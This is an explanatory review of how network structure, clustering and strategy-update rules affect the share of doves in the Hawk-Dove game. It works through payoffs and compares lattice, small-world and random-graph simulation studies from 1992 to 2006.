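# Network clustering and cooperation in the Hawk-Dove game on lattices, small-world networks and random graphs

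## The Hawk-Dove game, the networks and the measure of clustering

The Hawk-Dove game is a mathematical model of conflict between two individuals who want the same thing, such as food, territory or a mate. Each either fights for it (the hawk strategy) or gives way (the dove strategy). John Maynard Smith and George Price devised the game in 1973 to describe contests between animals. Economists and political scientists now use it too, and often call it Chicken. Tomassini, Luthi and Giacobini, in *Hawks and Doves on Small-World Networks*, mention the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 as a striking example.

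In evolutionary game theory, strategies that earn more in such a game spread through a population by reproduction or imitation, and strategies that earn less become rarer. In a large population where everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else, hawks and doves coexist at fixed shares. Most animals and people, though, repeatedly meet the same few neighbours, and those neighbours often meet one another. Studies of players on lattices have reached opposite conclusions about whether this helps doves.

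### The payoffs and the mixed-population share

Let G be the value of the prize and C the cost of an injury, with C larger than G. When two hawks meet, they fight. Each wins half the time and is injured the other half, so the average payoff is (G − C)/2, which is negative. When a hawk meets a dove, the hawk takes the whole prize and the dove retreats unharmed with nothing. When two doves meet, each gets half the prize on average.

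| | Against a hawk | Against a dove |
|---|---|---|
| A hawk earns | (G − C)/2 | G |
| A dove earns | 0 | G/2 |

A player does better as a hawk against a dove, since G is more than G/2, and as a dove against a hawk, since a payoff of zero is better than an expected loss. Each player therefore does best by doing the opposite of the other, so Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez (2009), in *Evolutionary game theory*, class the game as an anti-coordination game. In a population, whichever strategy is rare has an advantage for the same reason. A few hawks among doves win nearly every contest, and a few doves among hawks avoid the fights in which hawks lose more on average than they gain.

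The share at which the two advantages cancel follows from a short calculation. Call the share of doves x and let players meet at random. A dove then earns xG/2 on average, because it gets something only from other doves. A hawk earns xG + (1 − x)(G − C)/2. Subtracting the first from the second gives the hawk's advantage:

(C/2) × [x − (1 − G/C)]

The gain G and the cost C affect which strategy earns more only through their ratio, r = G/C, which lies between 0 and 1. Hawks earn more when the share of doves, x, is above 1 − r, and doves earn more when it is below. The two earn the same at x = 1 − r, the mixed-population share. If a disturbance moves the population away from this share, the strategy that has become too rare earns more and recovers.

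The replicator equation, which is standard in the field, expresses the same result as change over time. It sets a strategy's growth rate equal to its payoff advantage over the population average, so in this game x changes at the rate (C/2) × x(1 − x)(1 − r − x). The rate is zero when there are no doves, when there are only doves, and when x = 1 − r. Only the last of these states is stable.

With a prize of 6 and an injury cost of 10, r = 0.6. Two hawks then earn −2 each, two doves earn 3 each, and when a hawk meets a dove, the hawk earns 6 and the dove earns nothing. At equilibrium, 40% of the population are doves, because a dove then earns 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 on average and a hawk earns the same, 0.4 × 6 − 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. If everyone were a dove, everyone would earn 3, so the population is worse off at equilibrium than under full cooperation. Researchers interested in cooperation study the game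 for this reason, treating doves as cooperators and hawks as defectors.

### The same game as a snowdrift

Much of the work on networks uses a different story, in which two drivers are on either side of a snowdrift that blocks the road. Clearing it is worth b to each driver and takes labour worth c, with b > c. If both shovel, they share the labour and each gets b − c/2. If only one shovels, that driver gets b − c and the other gets b. If neither does, both get 0. *Models of cooperation based on the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Snowdrift game* (Doebeli and Hauert, 2005) gives the equilibrium share of cooperators as 1 − c/(2b − c).

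Two steps of arithmetic show that the two stories describe the same game. The four payoffs are usually written as R (reward) for a cooperator who meets a cooperator, S (sucker's payoff) for a cooperator who meets a defector, T (temptation) for a defector who meets a cooperator, and P (punishment) for two defectors. The first step is to subtract the hawk-hawk payoff, (G − C)/2, from all four Hawk-Dove payoffs, and the second is to divide the results by C/2.

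| Meeting | Hawk-Dove payoff | After subtracting (G − C)/2 | After dividing by C/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dove meets dove (R) | G/2 | C/2 | 1 |
| Dove meets hawk (S) | 0 | (C − G)/2 | 1 − r |
| Hawk meets dove (T) | G | (C + G)/2 | 1 + r |
| Hawk meets hawk (P) | (G − C)/2 | 0 | 0 |

The third column gives Snowdrift payoffs, with b = (G + C)/2 and c = G. Results of most Snowdrift simulations are reported in the form shown in the last column, where r is the same for both games because c/(2b − c) = G/C. With the prize of 6 and the injury of 10, T is 1.6 and S is 0.4. A curve of cooperators against r from a Snowdrift paper can therefore be overlaid directly on a curve of doves against r from a Hawk-Dove paper.

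Hauert's online tutorial *Cooperation in structured populations* (2004) gives the same rescaled payoffs but prints the Hawk-Dove ratio as 2s/(s + i), where s is the prize and i the injury. That expression equals c/b, whereas the tutorial's own formula for the Snowdrift game gives s/i, which is G/C.

Neither step changes what a rational player would do. In *Evolutionary games on graphs*, Szabó and Fáth (2007) state that, in general, multiplying all payoffs by a positive number or adding a constant to a column of the payoff table leaves the Nash equilibria unchanged. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies from which no player gains by changing alone. These changes to the payoffs can still affect the outcome under some rules for how strategies spread.

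Two other games appear often in the same literature. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a cooperator who meets a defector earns less than either of two defectors who meet, so defecting earns more whatever the other player does. With the payoffs R = 3, S = 0, T = 5 and P = 1 that Roca and colleagues use, a mixed population ends up with only defectors, although two cooperators earn three times as much as two defectors.

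In the Stag Hunt, for which the same review uses R = 6, S = 1, T = 5 and P = 2, each player does best by matching the other, because catching a stag takes two hunters and catching a hare takes one. A mixed population ends up all cooperators if their initial share is above a threshold, which is one half for these payoffs, and all defectors if it is below.

### Players on a network

Network reciprocity is the claim that cooperation can survive because cooperators interact mostly with neighbouring cooperators. The idea grew out of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Doebeli and Hauert describe how cooperators in that game survive on a lattice by forming compact groups, where their gains from one another offset their losses to defectors along the edge. Cooperators die out in a mixed population, so any survival on a network shows that the network helps them. In the Hawk-Dove game, doves survive in a mixed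 population even without grouping, so a network helps them only if it raises their share above 1 − r.

In all these models, each player occupies one position in a network, plays the game with every player it is linked to (its neighbours), and receives the sum or the average of the payoffs. A player's degree, k, is the number of neighbours it has. Most of the models use one of three kinds of network.

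The square lattice is like a chessboard with a player on every square. In the von Neumann neighbourhood, each player meets the 4 neighbours above, below, left and right. The Moore neighbourhood adds the 4 on the diagonals, making 8. Modellers usually join opposite edges of the board to form a ring-shaped surface, so that every player has the same number of neighbours.

A random graph links pairs of players picked by chance, regardless of distance, so degrees vary. At an average degree of 8, about one player in ten has four neighbours or fewer. Some studies use a random network in which every player has exactly k neighbours, so that this variation doesn't confuse a comparison. Roca and colleagues compared lattices with this kind of network to separate the effect of spatial arrangement from the effect of having few neighbours.

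Small-world networks lie between lattices and random graphs. Tomassini and colleagues build theirs from a lattice of 50 by 50 players with 8 neighbours each, which has 10,000 links. They visit every link and, with probability p, replace it with a new one between two players chosen at random, never duplicating an existing link, so the average degree stays at 8. At p = 0.01 this replaces about 100 links, and at p = 1 it replaces the whole lattice with a true random graph. The original method for building small-world networks moves only one end of each link, so even at p = 1 every player keeps at least half as many links as it started with, and some trace of the starting network survives.

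Rewiring a few links greatly shortens the routes across a network. Two players are on average about 17 steps apart on the 50-by-50 lattice, and about 4 on a random graph of the same size and average degree. Barrat and Weigt, in *On the properties of small-world network models*, found that in networks built from a ring, the share of links that must be rewired to halve the average distance falls in proportion to 1/N as the number of players N grows, so a roughly constant number of shortcuts is enough for a network of any size. Destroying the local pattern of links takes far more rewiring. Small-world networks are therefore useful for this question, because distance can change a lot in them while clustering changes little.

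### Measuring clustering

The clustering coefficient, Γ, is the probability that two neighbours of a player are themselves neighbours. It is calculated as the fraction of pairs of a player's neighbours that are linked, averaged over all players. Each linked pair forms a triangle with the player. Morita (2015), in *Evolutionary game on networks with high clustering coefficient*, lists film-actor collaborations, telephone calls and e-mails among the networks that are more clustered than random networks.

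On the 4-neighbour lattice, a player's four neighbours form six pairs. None of these pairs is linked, so Γ is 0. The neighbours above and to the right, for example, touch only at a corner, which does not count as a link.

The eight neighbours on the other lattice form 28 pairs. They make a closed ring around the player, with each linked to the next, which gives 8 links. The neighbours directly above and below the player are also each diagonally adjacent to those on the left and right, which adds 4 more. So 12 of the 28 pairs are linked, a fraction of 3/7, or about 0.43.

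In a random graph, two neighbours of a player are no more likely to be linked than any other two players. With 2,500 players and an average degree of 8, the probability that any two are linked is about 8/2,499, so Γ is about 0.003, which is close enough to zero for most purposes.

After rewiring, a triangle from the original lattice survives only if all three of its links stay in place, and each stays with probability 1 − p. The clustering coefficient should therefore be close to (1 − p)³ times its starting value. Barrat and Weigt derived this formula for the ring and compared it with simulated networks of up to 8,000 players. The formula nearly matched the measured values. Albert and Barabási (2002), in *Statistical mechanics of complex networks*, give the same formula using an equivalent measure, three times the number of triangles divided by the number of connected triples. The same reasoning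 applies to a square lattice, with a small error because moving both ends of a link makes degrees slightly uneven.

| Network | Clustering coefficient Γ |
|---|---|
| Square lattice, 4 neighbours | 0 |
| Square lattice, 8 neighbours | 3/7, about 0.43 |
| The same with p = 0.01 | about 0.42 |
| The same with p = 0.05 | about 0.37 |
| The same with p = 0.1 | about 0.31 |
| The same with p = 0.5 | about 0.05 |
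| Random graph, 2,500 players, average degree 8 | about 0.003 |

Tomassini and colleagues used rewiring probabilities of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1, and describe the clustering of their small-world networks as very close to that of the lattice. This is accurate at 0.01 but slightly overstated at 0.1, where the network has lost about a quarter of its triangles.

Γ counts triangles but not longer loops, so the 4-neighbour lattice, which has many loops of four, differs in local structure from a random graph even though its Γ is 0. When Morita compared lattice simulations with a formula that takes Γ as an input, the lattices with 4, 6 and 8 neighbours behaved as if Γ were about 0.5, 0.65 and 0.7, although the true values are 0, 0.4 and 0.43.

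In this literature, "cluster" also means a patch of neighbouring cooperators. This is separate from the clustering measured by Γ, which depends only on the links and not on the players' strategies. A large connected group of doves can form even on a 4-neighbour lattice, which has no triangles.

### How players change strategy

Besides the payoffs and the network, a model needs an updating rule, which determines how a player chooses its next strategy. Four rules account for most of the results, and one small arrangement is enough to distinguish them.

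Suppose everyone on a 4-neighbour lattice is a dove except two adjacent hawks, and r = 0.3, so the Snowdrift payoffs are R = 1, S = 0.7, T = 1.3 and P = 0. The dove at one end of the pair, in line with the two hawks, has one hawk and three doves as neighbours and earns (0.7 + 3)/4 = 0.925 per game. The hawk next to it has three dove neighbours and one hawk neighbour, and earns 3 × 1.3/4 = 0.975. The end dove's three dove neighbours meet only doves, so each earns 1.

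Under unconditional imitation, also called best-takes-over, a player copies whoever earned the most in its neighbourhood, itself included. Here the top earners are the doves that earned 1, so the player remains a dove. The choice is random only when there is a tie.

Under best response, a player picks the strategy that would earn it the most against its neighbours' current strategies, regardless of what others earn. With three doves and one hawk as neighbours, this player would earn 0.975 as a hawk instead of 0.925 as a dove, so it becomes a hawk. Unlike the imitation rules, best response can bring back a strategy that has died out, because a player can choose a strategy that nobody is using.

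Under the replicator rule, the player picks one neighbour at random and copies it with a probability proportional to the neighbour's payoff advantage. The player never copies a neighbour who earns less. To get this probability, Tomassini and colleagues divide the advantage by the largest possible payoff difference, which is 1.3 in these units. The dove picks the hawk one time in four and then copies it with probability 0.05/1.3, so its chance of becoming a hawk is about 1%.

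In one variant, all neighbours compete for the player's position at once, each with a chance proportional to its advantage. EvoLudo, Hauert's website of interactive simulations, uses this variant, which raises the chance to about 3.6% with the same payoffs.

With proportional updating, also called the Moran rule, the player copies a neighbour's strategy or keeps its own, with probabilities proportional to payoffs. The five payoffs add up to 4.9 and the hawk's is 0.975, so the dove has about a 20% chance of becoming a hawk. Under this rule a player may copy a neighbour with a lower payoff than its own, which the replicator rule excludes.

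Depending on the rule, the same dove in the same position therefore becomes a hawk with certainty, with probability 0.2, with probability 0.01 or not at all. These figures are for one decision by one player and do not show which rule favours doves in the long run, but they help explain why simulations of the same game on the same lattice can give different results.

Roca and colleagues point out that in a large population where everyone plays everyone, the replicator rule reproduces the replicator equation, so any departure from 1 − r on a network comes from the network. With the other three rules, a departure may come from the network, the rule or both. Tomassini and colleagues draw 1 − r on their plots for comparison, but similarly warn that two of their three rules do not reduce to the replicator equation and that their populations are finite.

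The rules also differ in how they respond to the rescaling that turns Hawk-Dove into Snowdrift. Roca and colleagues note that on networks where everyone has the same degree, the replicator rule, unconditional imitation and best response give the same results before and after rescaling. Results under proportional updating change, because adding a constant to every payoff reduces the relative differences between them. Proportional updating also cannot handle negative payoffs, so a modeller who starts from the Hawk-Dove form has to add a constant, as Tomassini and colleagues do with C.

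A hawk among hawks then has a payoff of (G + C)/2 and a fair chance of being imitated, whereas in the Snowdrift form it has a payoff of 0 and no chance. Results for proportional updating are therefore comparable only between papers that use the same baseline. Where degrees vary and players add up their payoffs over all neighbours, a constant added to each game also benefits those with many neighbours. Tomassini and colleagues avoid this by using average payoffs.

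The last choice is when players update their strategies. In synchronous updating, all players play, compare results and then update at once, like a species with separate generations. In asynchronous updating, one randomly chosen player at a time reconsiders while the others keep their strategies, and a time step usually means as many such updates as there are players.

On a lattice that starts with two hawks, best response leads to very different outcomes under synchronous and asynchronous updating. Every dove starts with at least three dove neighbours, so with synchronous updating all the doves become hawks at once. Every player then has only hawk neighbours and becomes a dove in the next step, and the population keeps alternating between all hawks and all doves. With asynchronous updating, the first dove to become a hawk changes its neighbours' situation before they choose, and the population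 settles into a stable mix of hawks and doves.

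## Lattice studies from 1992 to 2005 and their opposite results

Most research on games played on lattices goes back to *Evolutionary games and spatial chaos*, which Martin Nowak and Robert May published in 1992. They studied the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which cooperators die out in a well-mixed population. On their lattice, cooperators survived indefinitely, and many researchers came to expect lattices to help cooperators in other games too.

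### Cooperation on a lattice in the Prisoner's Dilemma

According to *Evolutionary games on graphs*, each player in Nowak and May's model either always cooperated or always defected. Players sat on a square lattice, and each played one game against each of its 8 neighbours and one against itself. Two cooperators earned 1 each, a defector earned b > 1 against a cooperator, and all other payoffs were zero. All players then updated at the same time by unconditional imitation.

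The simplest case is a single defector among cooperators. It earns 8b from its neighbours and nothing from playing against itself. Each of its neighbours earns 8, from seven cooperators and itself, and a cooperator further away earns 9. If b is below 9/8, the defector earns less than 9, so its neighbours copy the cooperators further out and the defector can't spread. The defector doesn't change either, because its neighbours all earn less than it does. The lattice stops changing, with solitary defectors scattered among the cooperators.

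At higher values of b, Nowak and May found patterns that kept changing while both strategies survived. For some values, the share of cooperators settled at the same level whatever the starting arrangement. Nowak and May argued that cooperators survived by forming groups.

In 1993 Huberman and Glance objected in *Evolutionary Games and Computer Simulations* that this result depended on synchronous updating. They argued that people and animals seldom act in unison, so a realistic simulation should update one player at a time. They repeated one of Nowak and May's simulations on a 99 by 99 lattice, starting with a single defector in the centre. With synchronous updating, they got the same symmetrical patterns as Nowak and May. With asynchronous updating, every player was a defector within about a hundred generations, and the same happened from any start that included at least one defector.

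Huberman and Glance also considered whether synchronous updating could be defended on the grounds that real players often act on old information. When they let players update one at a time using out-of-date payoffs, more cooperators survived with longer delays.

Nowak, Bonhoeffer and May replied in 1994 with *Spatial games and the maintenance of cooperation*, in which they defended the result for a variety of settings. In *Effect of spatial structure on the evolution of cooperation*, Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez (2008) write that most of the later evidence on the Prisoner's Dilemma supports the 1994 paper, and point out that Huberman and Glance had tested only one value of b. In their own simulations of unconditional imitation with 8 neighbours, the two kinds of timing gave similar results for most games. The main differences were at T above 5/3 and S below about 0.3, a region that includes the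 game Huberman and Glance had used. In the Hawk-Dove game, where T = 1 + r and S = 1 − r, this corresponds to r above about 2/3.

### More doves under unconditional imitation

Killingback and Doebeli applied Nowak and May's approach to the Hawk-Dove game in *Spatial evolutionary game theory* (1996), using unconditional imitation and synchronous updating on a lattice with 8 neighbours. Hawks were rarer than in a well-mixed population, so the share of doves was above 1 − r. They also tried other strategies, including Retaliator, which behaves like a dove until its opponent attacks and then fights back. Doebeli and Hauert report that Retaliator also spread more easily on a lattice.

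Doves can gain ground along a straight border with hawks. Suppose doves fill one half of an 8-neighbour lattice and hawks fill the other. A dove on the border has five dove neighbours and three hawk neighbours, so it earns a total of 5 + 3S. A hawk on the border has three dove neighbours and five hawk neighbours, so it earns 3T. The doves earn more if T − S is below 5/3. Hauert (2002) derives the same condition in *Effects of Space in 2×2 Games* for the edge of any square block of doves at least three players wide. In the Hawk-Dove game T − S equals 2r, so the doves earn more when r is below 5/6.

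At r = 0.6, for example, a border dove earns 5 + 3 × 0.4 = 6.2 and a border hawk earns 3 × 1.6 = 4.8. All the border hawks then become doves, so the border moves forward by one row. In a mixed population at this ratio, hawks would earn more than doves whenever doves exceeded 40% of the population.

Hawks can't advance across a straight border under this rule, because each border dove has neighbours in the row behind it that meet only doves and earn 8, while a border hawk never earns more than 6. The border therefore stays where it is when r is above 5/6.

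Lone hawks prevent doves from taking over the whole lattice, which would happen at any r below 5/6 if only straight borders mattered. A hawk earns the most when it is alone among doves. Its payoff is then 8T, or 8 + 8r, which is more than any dove can earn, so its eight neighbours all copy it, creating a block of nine hawks.

The hawks at the corners of the block have five dove neighbours each and earn 5 + 5r, more than the other hawks in the block. The doves around the block also have neighbours that earn 8, so they become hawks only if 5 + 5r is more than 8, which requires r to be above 3/5.

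- When r is below 3/7, the eight outer hawks all turn back into doves. The one in the middle remains, its neighbours copy it again, and the lattice alternates between one hawk and nine.
- When r is between 3/7 and 1/2, only the four corner hawks turn back at this step.
- When r is between 1/2 and 3/5, the block of nine stays as it is.
- When r is above 3/5, the block grows. Hawks spread outwards, but once the sides are long enough, doves cut back into the middle of each side as long as r is below 5/6.

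When r is below 5/6, doves advance along straight borders, but lone hawks still multiply, and the lattice ends up with both.

Hawks spread more easily on the 4-neighbour lattice. A lone hawk converts four doves, and each new hawk then has three dove neighbours and earns 3 + 3r. The doves around them can also copy doves that earn 4, so the hawks keep spreading when 3 + 3r exceeds 4. This happens when r is above 1/3, compared with 3/5 on the 8-neighbour lattice. Yet doves advance along a straight border at every r here, because a border dove earns 4 − r and a border hawk earns 1 + r. The border calculation alone is therefore a poor guide to the final share of doves.

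Hauert's simulations, which cover a wide range of games, also suggest that the two lattices differ. He used 51 by 51 players, three rules (unconditional imitation, a replicator-type rule and proportional updating), synchronous and asynchronous updating, and starting shares of 20% and 80% cooperators (doves). With 4 neighbours, doves were generally rarer than in a mixed population. With 8 neighbours, they were more common for T between roughly 1 and 2, which covers the whole Hawk-Dove game in its scaled form. Hauert warns that the outcome within this range depended heavily on the rule and the starting share. For example, starting with 80% doves and updating synchronously favoured doves. Rules that involved more chance gave results closer to those of a mixed population.

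Hauert kept his simulations short so that the edges of a small lattice would not influence the result. He let each run settle for 24 generations and then averaged over another 24. Roca and colleagues object that rules involving chance need more than ten times as long to settle on a lattice of this size. Hauert acknowledges that his method tends to overestimate the frequency of the rarer strategy. His results for the replicator-type rule and proportional updating, which involve chance, are therefore less reliable than those for unconditional imitation.

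### Fewer doves under a replicator-type rule

In 2004, Hauert and Doebeli reported in *Nature* that spatial structure often inhibits cooperation in the Snowdrift form of the game, the opposite of what Doebeli had found with Killingback. They placed 10,000 players on a lattice and gave each player 3, 4, 6 or 8 neighbours, depending on the layout.

Like EvoLudo, they used the variant of the replicator rule in which all neighbours compete for a player's position at once. This variant also leads to a dove share of 1 − r in a large mixed population.

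On the lattice, the proportion of doves exceeded 1 − r, the proportion in a mixed population, only when r was very small. Doebeli and Hauert report in their review that doves were already rarer than in a mixed population at moderate values of r. The shortfall was largest at high values. When r was high enough, the doves died out, whereas in a mixed population some survive at any r below 1.

The result held across several set-ups. The review's simulations use the simpler version of the rule, with a single random neighbour, and give the same pattern with both synchronous and asynchronous updating. Pair approximation, a calculation that tracks linked pairs of players, also gives fewer doves. According to EvoLudo, the choice among the four lattice layouts made no qualitative difference.

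Doebeli and Hauert base their explanation on the shape of the groups that doves form. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, compact groups protect cooperators. In the Hawk-Dove game, players gain by doing the opposite of their neighbours, which breaks up compact groups and leaves thin, branching ones. A thin group has a long border for its size, so its members meet many hawks.

EvoLudo illustrates this with a simulation that starts from a broad, straight stripe of doves with hawks on both sides, at a value of r where doves only just survive. At first the hawks can't get through, and the doves advance and grow branches into the hawks' territory. Some branches break off, and even single doves can survive. But once the border becomes irregular, hawks invade the stripe and reduce it to a skeleton.

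The payoffs on the 8-neighbour lattice show why an irregular border is a problem for doves, and why it matters more under some rules than others. With r = 0.6 again, suppose one border hawk has become a dove while the hawks on either side of it have not.

| Player | Neighbours | Total payoff |
|---|---|---|
| The new dove | 3 doves, 5 hawks | 3 + 5 × 0.4 = 5.0 |
| The hawk on either side of it | 4 doves, 4 hawks | 4 × 1.6 = 6.4 |
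| The dove directly behind it | 6 doves, 2 hawks | 6 + 2 × 0.4 = 6.8 |

Under unconditional imitation, the new dove stays a dove because the highest earners around it are the doves behind it. Under the replicator rule, it one time in four compares itself with one of the two hawks beside it, and may then copy that hawk. Under Hauert and Doebeli's rule, either hawk can replace it every time it updates.

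A dove that advances alone earns less than the hawks beside it when r is above 4/9, so under the two replicator-type rules it can turn back into a hawk. Under unconditional imitation, it turns back only when r is above 2/3, because up to that ratio the doves behind it earn more than the hawks. With synchronous unconditional imitation, the whole row advances together, so no dove on a straight border is left ahead on its own.

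This comparison covers only one step, and the two rules could still lead to similar shares in the long run. But it suggests that whether dove groups break up depends on how players copy one another as well as on the payoffs, whereas Doebeli and Hauert attribute the breakup to the payoffs.

Taylor and Day (2004) also had doubts about the explanation. In *Cooperate with thy neighbour?*, a commentary published alongside the paper, they note that the groups change from compact to finger-like where the cost of shovelling equals its benefit, which is also where the Prisoner's Dilemma becomes the Snowdrift game. They call this change in shape "perplexing".

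Roca and colleagues object that Nowak and May had found groups of cooperators very close to this same point. The payoffs and equilibria of the two games change smoothly there, so a sudden change in how groups form would need some other cause. Doves may still form thin groups in Hauert and Doebeli's simulations, but the objection suggests that the game's payoffs are not the whole reason.

Timing also mattered in a variant of the model where each player has its own probability of yielding, which others copy with small changes. In Hauert's tutorial, the lattice raised cooperation in this variant when players updated asynchronously and lowered it when they updated synchronously. For players that were always hawks or always doves, the lattice lowered cooperation with either kind of timing.

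### Best response and the staircase of dove shares

A year later, in *Spatial snowdrift game with myopic agents*, Sysi-Aho, Saramäki and colleagues studied players who don't copy anyone. Hauert and Doebeli's rule represents reproduction over many generations, in which successful strategies leave more copies. Sysi-Aho and colleagues wanted to model individuals' decisions, which happen much faster, so they used best response.

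Suppose a player has n neighbours, of which d are doves. It would earn d(1 + r) as a hawk and d + (n − d)(1 − r) as a dove. The hawk payoff is larger when d/n, the share of doves among its neighbours, is above 1 − r. Under this rule, the player therefore fights when the share is above 1 − r and yields when it is below. In a mixed population, the same condition applies to the share of doves in the whole population.

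On a lattice, by contrast, each player has only a few neighbours. With 8 neighbours, the share of doves among them can only be a multiple of 1/8, so players change their behaviour only when r passes a multiple of 1/8. For example, at both r = 0.26 and r = 0.37, a player yields with up to five dove neighbours and fights with six or more. A plot of the share of doves against r is therefore a staircase with eight steps, whereas a mixed population would give a straight line.

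Sysi-Aho and colleagues also calculated how many doves a stable lattice can hold. In a stable arrangement, doves make up at most a share 1 − r of each dove's neighbours and at least a share 1 − r of each hawk's. Averaging over all players puts the overall share of doves between (1 − r)/(2 − r) and 1/(1 + r). At r = 0.8, the share is between 0.17 and 0.56.

They found narrower limits for the 8-neighbour lattice by looking for small blocks that tile it. When r is below 1/8, a hawk is content only if all eight of its neighbours are doves. Repeating a 2-by-2 block with one hawk meets this condition and gives 3/4 doves. Repeating a 3-by-3 block with a hawk in the centre also meets it and gives 8/9.

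| Range of r | Dove neighbours needed for a player to fight | Share of doves in repeating patterns | Mixed-population share, 1 − r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1/8 | 8 | 0.75 to 0.89 | 1 to 0.875 |
| 1/8 to 2/8 | 7 or more | 0.67 to 0.80 | 0.875 to 0.75 |
| 2/8 to 3/8 | 6 or more | 0.50 to 0.67 | 0.75 to 0.625 |
| 3/8 to 4/8 | 5 or more | 0.50 to 0.67 | 0.625 to 0.5 |
| 4/8 to 5/8 | 4 or more | 0.44 to 0.50 | 0.5 to 0.375 |
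| 5/8 to 6/8 | 3 or more | 0.33 to 0.50 | 0.375 to 0.25 |
| 6/8 to 7/8 | 2 or more | 0.22 to 0.33 | 0.25 to 0.125 |
| 7/8 to 1 | 1 or more | 0.11 to 0.25 | 0.125 to 0 |

They then simulated 10,000 players who updated one at a time. A player who would have earned more with the other strategy switched with probability p. The value of p affected only how quickly the population settled, and the starting share of doves made little difference. The final shares were within the limits in the table at every r, although the hawks and doves were arranged irregularly, unlike in the repeating blocks.

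About 70% of the players were doves at r = 0.2 and about 30% at r = 0.8, compared with 80% and 20% in a mixed population (1 − r). Doves were somewhat rarer than in a mixed population at the low r and somewhat more common at the high r, where Hauert and Doebeli had found the largest shortfall. Doves survived at every r under best response because a player surrounded by hawks does better to yield, even when r is close to 1, and can do so without a dove to copy.

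These departures from 1 − r are modest. In their review, Roca and colleagues conclude that best response largely suppresses the effect of population structure. The staircase also appears on the 4-neighbour lattice, with four steps instead of eight. That lattice has no triangles, so the steps come from the small number of neighbours and don't require clustering.

### Three answers for the same game

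By 2005, simulations of the same game on the same 8-neighbour lattice had produced three different results. Killingback and Doebeli found that doves were more common than in a mixed population. Hauert and Doebeli found that doves were rarer over most of the range of r and absent at high r. Sysi-Aho and colleagues found that they were slightly rarer at low r and slightly more common at high r.

None of these studies could show how much clustering contributed, because all of them compared a lattice with a mixed population, in which players have no fixed neighbours. Hauert also compared lattices with 4 and 8 neighbours, but this change doubles the number of neighbours as well as raising the clustering coefficient from 0 to 3/7.

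The studies differed most obviously in their update rule. Sysi-Aho and colleagues argued that any general conclusion about space in this game has to take the rule into account, and that researchers should choose a rule that suits the system they are modelling. *Spatial effects in social dilemmas* (Hauert, 2006) similarly describes the size of the spatial effect as quite sensitive to the details of updating, and says that spatial structure may help cooperation in Snowdrift-type games but often harms it.

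*Promotion of cooperation on networks?* (2009) says that Sysi-Aho and colleagues repeated Hauert and Doebeli's study and changed only the update rule. It adds that a third version, using unconditional imitation, would have given evidence that spatial structure promotes cooperation in the Snowdrift game. Later simulations of all these rules on the same lattices confirmed this.

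## The 2006 simulations from lattice to random graph

The conflicting lattice results led Tomassini and colleagues to run the Hawk-Dove game again in 2006, comparing three update rules. They also changed the network in steps, from a lattice through small-world networks to a random graph, so that clustering varied while the average number of neighbours stayed at 8.

Ahmed and Elgazzar had already tried small-world networks in *On coordination and continuous hawk-dove games on small-world networks* (2000). They simulated a continuous version of the game with a rule they called Nash updating. The population alternated between two states over the whole range they studied, so there is no steady share of doves to compare with 1 − r. Synchronous best response produces the same kind of alternation on a lattice.

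### Five networks, three rules and two kinds of timing

Tomassini and colleagues compared the 50 by 50 lattice, three small-world networks with p = 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1, and the random graph with p = 1, each with 2,500 players. They avoided networks that rewiring had split into separate pieces.

Players received the average of their payoffs over all neighbours. Unlike Nowak and May's players, they did not play against themselves, because Tomassini and colleagues wanted results comparable with the two earlier Hawk-Dove studies on lattices. The three rules were the replicator rule with a single random neighbour, proportional updating and unconditional imitation. Combining these rules with five networks and two kinds of timing gave 30 combinations, each tested across the range of r.

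They ran each combination 50 times, for 5,000 time steps per run. Every run started on a new network with half the players randomly assigned as doves. They averaged the share of doves over the last ten steps. Starting with 10% or 90% doves made no qualitative difference in the long run. The population was a quarter the size of Hauert and Doebeli's, but the results were similar where the two studies overlap.

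### The replicator rule

Under the replicator rule, the share of doves was below 1 − r on all five networks over nearly the whole range of r, with both kinds of timing. This agrees with Hauert and Doebeli's result on lattices and extends it to small-world networks. On the lattice and the small-world networks, doves died out once r reached about 0.8, where a mixed population would still have 20% doves. A small share of doves survived at these ratios on the random graph.

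The random graph has almost no triangles, so clustering can't explain why doves were rarer there than in a mixed population. Players on a random graph still have only a few neighbours and keep the same ones throughout, which may be enough to make doves rarer. Clustering could explain only the difference in the share of doves between the random graph and the lattice. Tomassini and colleagues attribute this difference at high r to hawks that are neighbours of both doves in a linked pair. Such hawks are common on the lattice and very rare on the random graph.

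The small-world networks help to rule out another explanation, that some doves survived on the random graph because players there are closer together than on a lattice. Distances are much shorter on both the small-world networks and the random graph than on the lattice, yet the small-world networks gave results near those of the lattice.

The proportion of doves exceeded 1 − r only when r was very low. A lone hawk among doves earns 1 + r per game, more than any dove, so a neighbour eventually copies it. Each of the two hawks then has seven dove neighbours and one hawk neighbour, and earns 7(1 + r)/8 per game. A dove next to both hawks earns 1 − r/4, which is more than either hawk earns if r is below 1/9. The hawks are then likely to turn back into doves.

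With synchronous updating, both hawks in a pair can turn back into doves in the same step, so hawks eventually die out. But with asynchronous updating, one hawk always remains, and a neighbour copies it again. The pairs drift across the network in this way until they meet other pairs and merge. Each merged group then shrinks to a single pair, so after a long time very few hawks are left.

The share of doves was slightly lower at exactly r = 0 than just above it. At r = 0, a lone hawk earns the same as the doves around it, so neither copies the other and scattered hawks remain permanently.

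### Proportional updating

Under proportional updating at low r, doves were more common on the lattice and small-world networks than on the random graph, and their share rose with the amount of structure. At high r, the order was reversed. In Tomassini and colleagues' summary, structure favours whichever strategy is in the majority on the random graph. The pattern was stronger with asynchronous updating.

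Selection is fairly mild in this version of the rule, which adds the injury cost C to every payoff. The lowest payoff is then (G + C)/2, for a hawk that meets a hawk, and the highest is G + C, for a hawk that meets a dove. Because the highest is twice the lowest, no neighbour is ever more than twice as likely to be copied as another. A smaller constant would have made differences in payoff affect copying more strongly.

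Doves were also more common with asynchronous than with synchronous updating. Tomassini and colleagues explain this by the effect of copying on payoffs. When a player copies a neighbouring dove, each now has another dove next to it and both earn more, but copying a hawk gives each another hawk as a neighbour and both earn less. This advantage for doves depends on the copied player keeping its strategy. With synchronous updating, a dove may become a hawk in the same step in which its neighbour copies it, so the new dove loses the benefit.

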